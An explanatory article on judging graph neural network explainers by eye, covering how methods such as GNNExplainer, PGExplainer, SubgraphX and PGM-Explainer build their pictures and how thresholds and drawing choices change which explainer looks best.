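# Comparing explanations of graph neural network predictions by eye when the true explanation is unknown

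## What is being compared, and why real-world graphs have no answer key

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes (such as atoms or people) joined by edges (such as chemical bonds or friendships). Researchers use these networks in drug design, recommendation and fraud detection. Like other neural networks, they return a prediction without giving a reason for it, so researchers have built dozens of explainers. An explainer is a method that takes a trained network, called the target model, and one of its predictions, and picks out the parts of the input graph that account for that prediction.

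Different explainers often pick out different parts of the same graph. To tell which one is right, a researcher needs to know which part the network used, and nobody knows this for real-world graphs. Researchers therefore often draw the highlighted parts side by side and judge which look sensible. How much this qualitative comparison can establish depends on what the drawings show.

### A molecule as a graph

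The graph of ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has three nodes in a row if we leave out the hydrogen atoms: two carbons and an oxygen (C–C–O). A table called the adjacency matrix has a 1 for each bonded pair of atoms and a 0 for every other pair. A second table holds the node features, a short list of numbers for each atom. In the simplest version, a carbon gets (1, 0) and an oxygen gets (0, 1).

The network works through this input in rounds, or layers, of message passing. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, write one round for a node v as

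$$z_v^{(k+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(z_v^{(k)},\ \text{AGG}(\{\text{MSG}(z_v^{(k)}, z_u^{(k)}) : (u,v) \in E\})\big)$$

where z is the node's current list of numbers, which starts out as its features, and E is the set of edges. Each neighbour u sends a message (MSG), the node combines the messages it receives (AGG), and it merges the result with its own numbers (UPDATE).

Suppose each message is simply the neighbour's current numbers, and AGG and UPDATE both add. After one round, the end carbon, whose only neighbour is the other carbon, holds (2, 0). The middle carbon holds (2, 1) and the oxygen (1, 1). The two carbons started with identical features but now differ because they have different neighbours. After a second round, the end carbon holds (4, 1), so information about the oxygen has reached it through the middle carbon. A real network multiplies by learned weights and applies a non-linear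 function in every round, so nobody can read its numbers as counts of atoms.

In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node from that node's final numbers, such as whether an atom belongs to an alcohol group. In graph classification, it pools the numbers of all the nodes to predict one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues tried out some of the earliest graph explainers on the blood-brain barrier task in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019).

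The type of task limits what an explanation can contain. As Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) point out in *ZORRO*, a network with L layers labels a node using only the nodes at most L steps away. A one-layer network therefore cannot use the oxygen when it labels ethanol's end carbon, so an explanation that highlighted the oxygen would be wrong, even if a chemist found it sensible. In graph classification, every node feeds into the prediction, and the explanation may consist of separate pieces, as Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) note in *GNNExplainer* about their own widely used explainer.

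### From scores to a highlighted subgraph

An explanation can describe a model's overall behaviour or a single prediction. Visual comparisons mostly deal with single predictions, such as which atoms led the model to give a molecule its label. According to Li, Yang and colleagues' experimental survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), some explainers return a subgraph directly, but most give every edge a score. These scores form a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1. For ethanol, the mask might give the C–O bond 0.9 and the C–C bond 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 turns this into a hard mask, with 1 for C–O and 0 for C–C, and the drawing then shows the C–O bond in bold and the rest in grey. A threshold of 0.1 would put the whole molecule in bold. Masks can also cover nodes or single features, which matters when a feature has its own meaning, such as an atom's charge.

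In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey that sorts explainers by design, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) note that an algorithm can improve a soft mask in small steps by following gradients, while a hard mask, made of zeros and ones, calls for sampling or similar workarounds. The drawback of soft masks is what they call "introduced evidence". An edge with weight 0.2 still carries a weakened message, and a bond at one-fifth strength may act on the network as new information or as noise. Funke and colleagues also cite several studies in which readers struggled with graded scores and preferred the clear in-or-out selection that a hard mask gives.

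The threshold makes the explanation easier to read, but it also changes what the reader is judging. An explainer that tunes a soft mask measures how the network's output changes when edges are weakened. After thresholding, the reader sees a subgraph in which each edge is either present or absent, and the network may never have processed that subgraph.

### The labelling rule, the believed rule and the learned rule

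Suppose one explainer highlights ethanol's C–O bond and another highlights its C–C bond. One could choose between these explanations using any of three rules, which people often conflate when discussing explainers.

- The labelling rule is whatever produced the labels. For a laboratory measurement it is the chemistry of the molecule and its target, plus the errors of the test.
- The believed rule is what people in the field take the reason to be.
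- The learned rule is what the target model computes from its input once training is over.

A true explanation of a prediction has to describe the rule that the network learned and applied to that input. Labels are evidence about the rule used to assign them, and a chemist's expertise is evidence about the rule chemists believe to be true, so neither is enough to establish what the network does.

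*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that separates the rules. It used molecules from research on ADRB2, a human receptor protein. One hypothesis holds that a molecule binds to this protein if it has a benzene ring, a two-carbon chain and a positively charged amine (a nitrogen group) at the end of the chain. The team relabelled every molecule using this hypothesis alone, which made 934 molecules positive and 14,290 negative. This made the labelling rule identical to the believed rule and left no measurement error in the labels.

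A graph network trained on these labels had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on molecules it had not seen. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative. The team then used an explainer called Integrated Gradients to colour each atom by its contribution to the prediction. Only the charged amine stood out consistently. The AUC of the colouring itself, which would be 1.0 if every atom in the ring-chain-amine pattern outranked every atom outside it, was 0.11.

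A number that low could mean either that the explainer misidentified what the network was using, or that the network had learned something other than the planted rule. To find out which, the team made a small change to a correctly classified molecule so that it no longer fitted the pattern. The network should have switched to "does not bind", but its score only fell from 0.999 to 0.995.

The same thing happened with other planted rules. The team tested sixteen more, on data balanced so that every combination of the relevant fragments was equally common. For the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", one network scored 0.995 on new molecules, but the atom colouring matched the rule at only 0.70. Guided by the misplaced colours, the researchers altered a molecule while keeping the rule satisfied, and the predicted probability of binding dropped from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one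 such alteration for every rule where the colouring matched poorly. These alterations show that the networks had not learned the planted rules, and they are better evidence than the colouring alone because they come from the networks' own predictions. The molecules were hand-picked, however, so they can't be used to estimate how often the networks go wrong.

McCloskey and colleagues trace the problem to the data. Chemists choose which molecules to test, and their choices make some fragments occur together. A network can therefore rely on a fragment that only accompanies the one responsible for the property and still predict correctly throughout the collection. Held-out molecules come from the same collection, so the shortcut works on them too and test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

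Artificial graphs have a milder version of this problem. In a popular test, the labels depend on a planted five-node "house", but *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle inside the house predicts the label about as well as the whole house, so a network doesn't need all of it.

With real data, the labelling rule is itself unknown, often because the network was trained to find it. Yuan and colleagues observe that in chemistry and biology, the domain knowledge needed to judge an explanation may not exist yet. Collecting correct explanations from experts would not solve this problem. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explainers, cautions that it is not always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth in its decision. Li and colleagues point out that if people already knew how the model reasons, they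 would not need to explain it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still ranks the lack of ground truth outside synthetic settings as the deepest difficulty in explaining these networks.

The learned rule is fully recorded in the model's weights, and anyone who has them can replay every multiplication that led to a prediction. But the replay is far too long for a person to follow, and it does not single out a small subgraph. There may not be a single subgraph to find, either. Funke and colleagues found predictions for which two explanations with no part in common were each sufficient, because the graph carried the same information twice. An answer key for such a prediction would need more than one correct entry.

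### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language models, but graph researchers have adopted its terms. Judging plausibility means comparing an explanation with the believed rule, while judging faithfulness means comparing it with the learned rule.

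The ADRB2 network shows that an explanation can look right to a chemist without being faithful to the network, and that a more faithful one can look wrong. If an explainer highlighted the ring, the chain and the amine, a chemist who held the hypothesis would recognise the whole pattern and approve, but the picture would misdescribe the network. The colouring that McCloskey and colleagues obtained highlights only the amine, so it looks incomplete to the same chemist. It is nevertheless more faithful, and it led the team to the network's mistake.

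Jacovi and Goldberg give a starker example, an imaginary system that explains a model's decisions about texts by highlighting words. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People would do better at their task with this system because they could recognize an error from the highlighted punctuation, but none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge relies on a predicted risk of reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

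Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Correct labels do not help either, because they reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes. The same argument applies to someone looking at a drawn subgraph. Faithfulness can still be assessed, but only through indirect evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that nobody can currently observe a language model's decision process directly, that the available tests are proxies that rely on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can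 vary across tasks and models.

Graph researchers also use "plausibility" for a measure of how well an explanation agrees with an annotated pattern. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states the assumption that this pattern is one "that an accurate GNN is expected to have learned" (GNN is short for graph neural network). Most visual comparison relies on this assumption, which is a reasonable starting point. If the network has learned the believed rule, a plausible picture is probably faithful too. But an accurate network can learn something else, as the perfectly accurate ADRB2 network did.

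Without that assumption, plausibility scores are hard to interpret. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) measured plausibility on two synthetic datasets, the only ones in the study with annotated patterns. On one of them, explanations of a standard graph network scored 0.72 with GNNExplainer and 0.22 with Integrated Gradients, while random scores would achieve 0.5. Integrated Gradients may have failed, or the network may have relied on something outside the annotated pattern.

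### Where comparison by eye came from

Comparing explanations by eye began with images. The earliest saliency maps coloured each pixel of a photograph by how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in it. These maps were noisy, and a series of refinements made them cleaner. One refinement, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their maps. Chaszczewicz reviewed this history in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) and found that none of the main refinements came with a quantitative evaluation. Daniel Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, followed earlier work and assessed the maps visually because there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation".

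Judging explanations by eye made some sense for photographs, since anyone can see whether the coloured pixels lie on a bird or on the sky behind it. Even so, a clean outline of the bird is evidence only about the rule people believe the network uses. A year later, other researchers obtained convincing maps from networks trained on random labels.

Researchers borrowed both the methods for explaining graph predictions and the way of judging them from work on images. Pope and colleagues adapted several image methods to graphs, as did Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*. The second paper used a toy problem in which a disease spreads between people along certain edges, and tested three explainers on why one person had become infected. All three identified the relevant nodes and edges. The researchers preferred layer-wise relevance propagation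 because they found its results "more natural", closer to how a person would describe cause and effect. They then applied it to a network that predicts how well compounds dissolve in water. The method gave positive scores to alcohol groups and negative scores to repeated carbon rings, which matches what chemists know about solubility.

Other researchers had tested explanations of image predictions by greying out the most important pixels and measuring the effect on the prediction. Baldassarre and Azizpour warned that this test is harder to apply to graphs, because removing one atom can turn a molecule into a different compound or an impossible one, whereas greying out one pixel barely changes a photograph. In a hand-crafted example, they used knowledge of chemistry to remove atoms from a molecule in order of importance.

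Ying and colleagues set the pattern that many later papers followed. They calculated accuracy on synthetic graphs, where they had planted the answer, but on real graphs they drew pictures and judged them by the rule believed to hold in the data. Their explainer highlighted carbon rings and two nitrogen-containing groups in molecules that cause mutations, and they called this correct because chemists already associated those groups with mutation. In question-and-answer threads on Reddit, it highlighted two or three users connected to many others, which they said "makes sense" because a few experts tend to answer most of the questions.

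Comparing explanations by eye is also less reliable for graphs than for images, because viewers cannot tell at a glance what a graph shows. Pope and colleagues remark that non-experts cannot intuitively pick out the relevant part of a graph, such as the atoms that give a molecule some property, and they offer this as a reason why graphs need explainers even more than images do. It is equally a reason to doubt an untrained viewer's judgment of the explanations.

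### The steps of a comparison

A full comparison has five steps.

1. Run: apply each explainer to the same target model and the same predictions.
2. Draw: turn the scores into pictures, which means choosing a threshold, a layout and the examples to show.
3. Read: match the highlighted parts against a pattern that someone knows or expects.
4. Rate: ask other people, preferably with relevant expertise, how convincing they find the pictures.
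5. Check: alter the graph or the model, and see whether the prediction and the explanation change as they should.

Running the explainer and drawing its output determine what the reader sees, and a poor choice in either step can make a good explainer look bad. Reading and rating the explanations measure plausibility, while only checking them can provide evidence about faithfulness. For their real-world graphs, Ying and colleagues read the explanations but did not rate or check them.

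## Running the explainers: how each method's design shapes its picture

Every explainer has a built-in definition of importance and limits on what it can return. Both shape the picture before anyone chooses a threshold or a layout. Two explainers can highlight different parts of the same molecule even when both work as designed, because they measure different things about the network.

Most visual comparisons draw on the same few methods: gradient saliency, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer.

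### Gradient saliency

As with images, gradient saliency treats an input as important if a slight change in it strongly changes the network's output. This rate of change is the gradient. Baldassarre and Azizpour score an input x by the squared length of the gradient:

$$S(x) \propto \lVert \nabla_x f \rVert^2$$

Here f is the network's output. A single backward pass yields every score, so the method needs no training or search. Squaring removes the sign, so the picture cannot show whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output.

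Researchers use the name "gradient" for several procedures. Ying and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the entries of the adjacency matrix, which gives every edge a score. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, add up the gradients of each node's features and highlight the nodes with the largest totals. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, test two versions, one of which scores the nodes first and then gives each edge the average score of its two nodes. These procedures can produce different pictures of the same prediction, so a figure labelled "gradient" needs a note identifying the procedure.

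In the toy problem where a disease spreads between people, the squared gradient gave a high score to the infected person rather than to the neighbour who infected them. This correctly measures sensitivity, since the output would rise if that person had been sicker at the start, but it is an odd explanation of how the infection happened. A variant that discards negative gradients found the source, but gave very little weight to the edge the disease travelled along.

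The target model's inputs and design can also leave gaps in the picture. If the edges have no features, or all have the same ones, a method that takes gradients of features gives the edges no score, even though the connections carry information. If a node keeps only the largest of its neighbours' messages, the gradient flows back only to the neighbour that sent it, so a person with two sick neighbours would appear to have caught the disease from just one of them.

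Saturation causes another kind of gap. Suppose a network outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are each 1 if a particular nitro group is present and 0 if not. With both groups present, a small decrease in either a or b leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero, but removing both groups would take the output to 0. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that gradients show sensitivity, which does not accurately reflect importance. Ying and colleagues think the problem is worse for adjacency matrices, whose entries are 0 or 1, because the gradient can be very large over a tiny interval and small everywhere else.

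### GNNExplainer: a new mask for every prediction

GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It states this goal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\max_{G_S} MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

Y is the predicted label, G_S is a candidate subgraph, X_S holds its node features, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term does not depend on the subgraph, so the method minimizes the second by looking for the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty in the network's prediction.

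Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even 20 edges allow about a million combinations. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a soft mask, and minimise

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X = X_c\big)$$

A_c is the adjacency matrix of the part of the graph that can affect the prediction, and X_c holds the features of its nodes. M is a table of adjustable numbers, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies A_c and σ(M) entry by entry. P_Φ is the probability the target model assigns to class y. The method adjusts M by gradient descent for 100 to 300 rounds, then starts over for the next prediction. It can learn a second mask over node features in the same way.

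On its own, this objective gives little reason to remove anything, because the full graph already produces the prediction. Two penalties make the mask smaller and sharper:

- The size penalty adds up the entries of the mask. At the weight Ying and colleagues used, 0.005, one entry at full strength costs about as much as a fall in the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.985.
- The entropy penalty is −m log m − (1−m) log(1−m) for an entry m. It equals 0.69 at m = 0.5, 0.33 at m = 0.9, and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes entries towards a clear in-or-out choice.

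GNNExplainer's pictures often show part of a motif, or a motif with stray edges nearby, partly because its objective rewards a subgraph for being sufficient for the prediction. If one of two nitro groups is enough, the size penalty favours dropping the other. Neither penalty rewards the mask for completing a ring or joining two pieces. *Applying Graph Explanation to Operator Fusion* (2025) also points out that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score nodes or edges independently, so nothing guarantees a connected explanation.

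Ying and colleagues expected explanations in node classification to be connected, because a detached edge cannot send messages to the target node. This argument holds for the full mask, but it can fail when only the highest-scoring part is drawn, since that may leave out a weak link in the middle. *GraphXAIN* (2024), a method that turns explanations into written narratives, includes an example where two influential nodes appeared cut off from the target until the picture was expanded to 14 nodes.

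The picture can also change from one run to the next. The method settles on a mask that is locally good but not guaranteed to be the best, so a single picture may reflect where the search happened to start. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *EiG-Search* that explainers that train an auxiliary model, among which they include GNNExplainer, can explain the same graph differently in different runs.

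### PGExplainer: one scoring network for a whole dataset

PGExplainer keeps GNNExplainer's objective but changes where the mask comes from. Instead of learning a separate number for every edge of every graph, it trains one small neural network to score edges across the dataset. For graph classification, the score of the edge between nodes i and j is

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;\ z_j])$$

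where z_i and z_j are the nodes' final numbers in the target model, and MLP_Ψ is the scoring network. For node classification, the input also includes the final numbers of the node whose label needs explaining, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another.

During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random edge weight:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

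ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. The target model then makes a prediction from the weighted graph. If this differs from the original prediction, the training procedure adjusts the scoring network. Size and entropy penalties again keep the explanations small and sharp. After training, the network scores a new graph in one pass.

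This design makes the pictures more uniform. Two edges get the same score whenever the nodes at their ends have the same final numbers. In a symmetrical molecule with a nitro group at each end, both groups therefore get the same scores, whereas GNNExplainer can keep one and drop the other. Luo and colleagues' molecular figure fits this pattern, since PGExplainer highlights both nitro groups while GNNExplainer highlights only part of one. They also found that results varied less when they trained the scoring network on more examples.

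Luo and colleagues attribute PGExplainer's better accuracy to its "global view" of the target model, but this view could also hide exceptions. If the network relies on nitro groups in most molecules, a scorer trained on all the molecules may highlight a nitro group even in the one where the network used something else. Consistent pictures across a dataset are evidence of a shared scoring rule, which may not fit every prediction.

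### SubgraphX: a search for one connected piece

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which compares whole subgraphs instead of scoring edges. It finds them with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search.

Each pass of the search starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, the method keeps only the largest piece. To choose the next removal, it combines the average result of earlier passes with a bonus for promising options it has rarely tried. After 20 passes, it returns the highest-scoring small subgraph it has found.

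The score is a Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one contributes. Here the winnings are the network's predicted probability. The candidate subgraph G_i counts as one player, and every node outside it is another:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

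P is the set of all players, and S ranges over every group of players that excludes G_i. The bracket is how much G_i adds to S, and the fraction is the weight of S in the average.

In ethanol, for example, the candidate could be the middle carbon together with the oxygen. The only other player is then the end carbon, so S is either empty or contains that carbon, and each case has a weight of one half. The model might predict "alcohol" with a probability of 0.1 given no atoms, 0.7 given the candidate alone, 0.2 given the end carbon alone and 0.9 given all the atoms. The candidate then adds 0.6 when S is empty and 0.7 when S contains the end carbon, so its Shapley value is 0.65. Averaging over groups captures interactions that testing the candidate alone would miss.

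The number of groups doubles with every extra node, so SubgraphX considers only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the candidate, and samples 100 groups. It leaves a node out by setting the node's features to zero and keeping its edges. In a test by Yuan and colleagues on 50 molecules, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule with these shortcuts and more than ten hours without sampling. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds. PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training, so it takes less total time than GNNExplainer after about 23 molecules.

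A SubgraphX picture shows one compact piece of the graph, including every edge between the chosen nodes. Lu and colleagues point out that if three nodes form a triangle, selecting them brings in all three edges, so the method cannot return an explanation that contains only two of those edges.

### Connectedness as a built-in preference

Yuan and colleagues restrict SubgraphX's search to connected subgraphs because "disconnected nodes are hard to understand". When they later compare the pictures, they treat the connectedness of its explanations as an advantage over GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which select "discrete edges". This reasoning is circular, because SubgraphX can only return connected subgraphs and would do so even if random numbers replaced the Shapley values.

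The SubgraphX experiments include a control that uses the same search but scores each subgraph by the network's prediction for it. Both methods are restricted to connected pieces, so any difference between their pictures has to come from the scores. On molecules, the control found the key pieces but included several extra edges. That difference is evidence about Shapley values, whereas the contrast between SubgraphX's connected pieces and other methods' scattered edges mostly reflects the search space.

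Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the predicted probability fell when they blanked out the highlighted nodes. The average drop was 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. The test does not directly reward connectedness, but it does favour SubgraphX, because it blanks out nodes by setting their features to zero, the same operation SubgraphX uses to calculate its scores.

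Researchers can make other methods produce connected pictures too. In their figures, Ying and colleagues kept only one connected piece of each explanation, for both GNNExplainer and its competitors, on the grounds that the correct explanations in all their datasets were connected. This helps explain why GNNExplainer's explanations look tidy in its own paper and scattered in later ones. Luo and colleagues describe an optional penalty that encourages neighbouring edges to enter or leave the explanation together. They left it out of their main comparison for fairness, but showed on a noisy synthetic graph that increasing its weight turned separate fragments into a connected subgraph. *L2XGNN* (2022), which trains a network to select its own explanatory subgraphs, shows results with and without a connectedness constraint and calls the connected ones "more natural".

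Preferring connected explanations is reasonable in some settings. In node classification, information has to travel along a path to reach the target node, and in chemistry, the atoms of a functional group are bonded to each other. But a graph classifier can use several separate pieces of the graph, and then a connected picture is wrong or misleading.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with p-dinitrobenzene, a carbon ring with nitro groups at two opposite corners. The molecule has 12 atoms, not counting hydrogen. The smallest connected piece that contains both nitro groups has 10, including four ring carbons. SubgraphX has to leave out part of the nitro groups if its size limit is lower than that, and if the limit is higher, the picture can include most of the ring even when the ring didn't affect the network's prediction. A chemist who associates carbon rings with mutations might then take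 the highlighted ring as confirmation.

Their own method, EiG-Search, ranks the edges, tries the top one, the top two and so on, and keeps the set that scores best both when it is removed from the graph and when it is kept alone. The explanation can have several separate pieces, and its size can vary from graph to graph. But the method has a built-in preference for edges over nodes. Lu and colleagues define the "intuitiveness" of an explanation as the share of its separate pieces that contain at least one edge, and prove that choosing edges always scores at least as well as choosing nodes. This follows from the definition, since an edge always includes both of its end nodes. The proof doesn't show whether people find such pictures more intuitive.

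### PGM-Explainer: a picture of statistical dependence

PGM-Explainer needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, and it works in three stages.

1. It makes many copies of the graph, 800 for most of Vu and Thai's synthetic datasets. In each copy, it picks some nodes at random and replaces their features with the average over all nodes. It then records which nodes it changed and which predictions shifted.
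2. It runs statistical tests on these records and keeps the nodes most strongly associated with the prediction.
3. It fits a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows describe how the probabilities of several variables depend on each other.

To choose among possible diagrams B, it uses a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity:

$$\text{score}(B) = \ell(B) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,\text{Dim}(B)$$

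where ℓ(B) is the log-likelihood of the records under the best-fitting version of the diagram, n is the number of copies and Dim(B) measures the diagram's complexity.

The resulting picture looks like a graph explanation, but an arrow between two nodes stands for a statistical dependence, and the input graph may have no edge between them. In Vu and Thai's example, the diagram gives a node a 47.2% chance of receiving its predicted label when nothing is known about its neighbours, and a 65.8% chance once the state of one neighbour is known. An edge mask cannot show this kind of conditional probability.

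The arrows do not show which way messages travel, either. Vu and Thai offer an option that forbids arrows from pointing away from the target. In one example, switching it on left the set of nodes unchanged but reversed one arrow and added two others. Comparing only the nodes is therefore safer in side-by-side figures. The selected nodes can lie far apart, because the method tests whether they are associated with the prediction, not whether they are neighbours.

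Because the method changes features and never removes edges, it can capture the graph's structure only indirectly. If every node has the same features, as in some synthetic graphs, replacing them with the average changes nothing, so the user has to choose another way to perturb the graph.

### B-cos networks: explanations from the model's own computation

The methods so far try to explain a finished network from outside or by probing its gradients. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, change the network instead, so that its computation can be rewritten as a sum of contributions from the input. They replace its usual layers with B-cos transforms, which researchers had already used for images and text. Each unit j computes

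$$f(x)_j = \lVert x \rVert\; |c(x,\hat w_j)|^{B}\; \text{sgn}\big(c(x,\hat w_j)\big)$$

where ŵ_j is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. A larger B means that the unit responds strongly only when the two are closely aligned.

For any input x, this formula is equivalent to multiplying x by a table of weights W(x) that depends on x. The same is true of the whole network as long as each node adds up its neighbours' messages. Each feature's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. To draw an explanation, Groß and colleagues add up each node's contributions and highlight the nodes with the largest totals.

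These pictures can include several separate pieces, and making them requires no second model or search. An explanation took about one millisecond, compared with roughly 300 for GNNExplainer. The pictures can also highlight parts that a person would not. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, some highlighted regions lay in the corners because the network used each region's coordinates as features.

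Groß and colleagues regard the explanations as faithful by construction. They are faithful in that the contributions account for the whole output, but a feature's contribution is not the effect of removing it. For example, suppose a unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The first feature contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But if we set the second feature to zero, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3. A node with no contribution can therefore affect the prediction by changing the weights that apply to other nodes.

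The approach also can't explain a network that has already been trained in the usual way. It assigns contributions to nodes and their features but not to edges, and it sometimes lowers accuracy. On a set of compounds tested against lung cancer cells, the F1 score, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1, was 0.72 for the B-cos network and 0.80 for a standard one. On the digits, the B-cos network scored higher, at 0.93 against 0.86.

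### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Every explainer should explain the same network, with the same trained weights. Otherwise, two pictures may differ because the networks learned different rules. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) runs its own explainer and SubgraphX on the same fixed networks, and one setting controls the random numbers in both programs. Methods whose explanations are built into the network can't share a network with the others in this way. Groß and colleagues had to compare explanations of a B-cos network with GNNExplainer's explanations of a standard one, and Ying and colleagues trained a separate network to include a method based on attention weights.

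The explainers should also explain the same prediction and answer the same question about it. GNNExplainer's objective contains a class label, which can be either the class the network predicted or the correct one. For a misclassified molecule, a researcher can use the predicted class to investigate why the network made its mistake, or the correct class to investigate what would support the right answer.

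A limit on explanation size affects methods differently depending on whether it counts nodes or edges. Yuan and colleagues gave all methods the same maximum number of nodes. With a limit of six nodes, a method that selects connected subgraphs can show a complete six-atom ring, which has six edges, while a method that picks scattered edges can show only three edges. With a limit of six edges, the scattered edges can touch twelve nodes, twice as many as the ring. Any rule that keeps only the largest connected piece should also apply to every method or to none.

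Tuning effort can matter as much as the choice of method. When Vu and Thai ran GNNExplainer's published code with its default settings, it scored below the figures in the original paper. They suspected that the original settings were not available to them, and reported both sets of results:

| Synthetic dataset | GNNExplainer, published | GNNExplainer, default code | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
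| 1 | 0.925 | 0.729 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.862 | 0.954 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.878 |

On dataset 1, PGM-Explainer leads GNNExplainer's default results by 0.24 and its published results by 0.04. On datasets 4 and 5, its lead over the published results is less than 0.01. Part of the gap between the default and published results may come from scoring, since Ying and colleagues measured how well GNNExplainer ranked edges, while Vu and Thai counted correct nodes. Either way, a picture made with the default code may not show GNNExplainer at its best.

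*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reduces this problem by searching over the same learning rates and weight decays for each explainer that has settings to tune. But such a search can still leave out a setting that matters for one method. The paper fixes PGExplainer's temperature at 0.1, whereas Luo and colleagues lowered it from 5 to 2 during training and reported that relatively high temperatures worked well.

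On real-world graphs, the true explanation is unknown, so researchers can't tune an explainer against it. If researchers adjust an explainer until its pictures match their expectations, the match is no longer evidence that the explainer works. They can avoid this by fixing the settings before looking at the pictures, giving each explainer the same number of trials, and repeating the final run with several random starting points.

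## Drawing the explanations: cut-offs, size, layout and choice of examples

Most explainers return a list of scores, but readers compare pictures. To make the picture, someone has to decide how many edges to highlight, whether to tidy up the result, where to place the nodes, how to colour them and which graphs to show. Any of these decisions can change which explainer looks best.

### One set of scores, several pictures

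Toluene has six carbon atoms in a ring and a seventh attached to it. Without the hydrogens, its graph has seven edges. Suppose an explainer scores the ring bonds, in order around the ring, at 0.91, 0.88, 0.61, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59, and the bond to the seventh carbon at 0.20. If we keep the three highest scores, the picture shows two neighbouring bonds and a separate one on the far side of the ring. If we keep six, it shows the complete ring. A chemist could easily dismiss the first picture as noise and accept the second, although both come from the same scores.

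Researchers call this rule top-k selection. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power-grid data, lists two alternatives: keep every edge above a threshold score, or keep as many edges as a chosen sparsity allows. In one of its tests, *BAGEL* uses the mean score as the threshold. On toluene, these rules give four different pictures:

| Rule | Bonds kept | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
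| Above the mean score (0.63) | 2 | Two neighbouring ring bonds |
| Top three | 3 | Two neighbouring bonds and a separate one |
| Sparsity of at least 0.4 | 4 | A chain of five atoms |
| Above 0.5 | 6 | The complete ring |

The top-three picture shows the bond scoring 0.62 in bold and the one scoring 0.61 in grey, the same contrast as between bonds scoring 0.91 and 0.20.

Suppose a second explainer scores the ring bonds at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, and the outer bond at 0.70. With the three highest-scoring edges highlighted, its drawing shows an unbroken arc and looks tidier than the first explainer's. With six, its drawing includes the outer bond and leaves a gap in the ring, so the first explainer's looks better.

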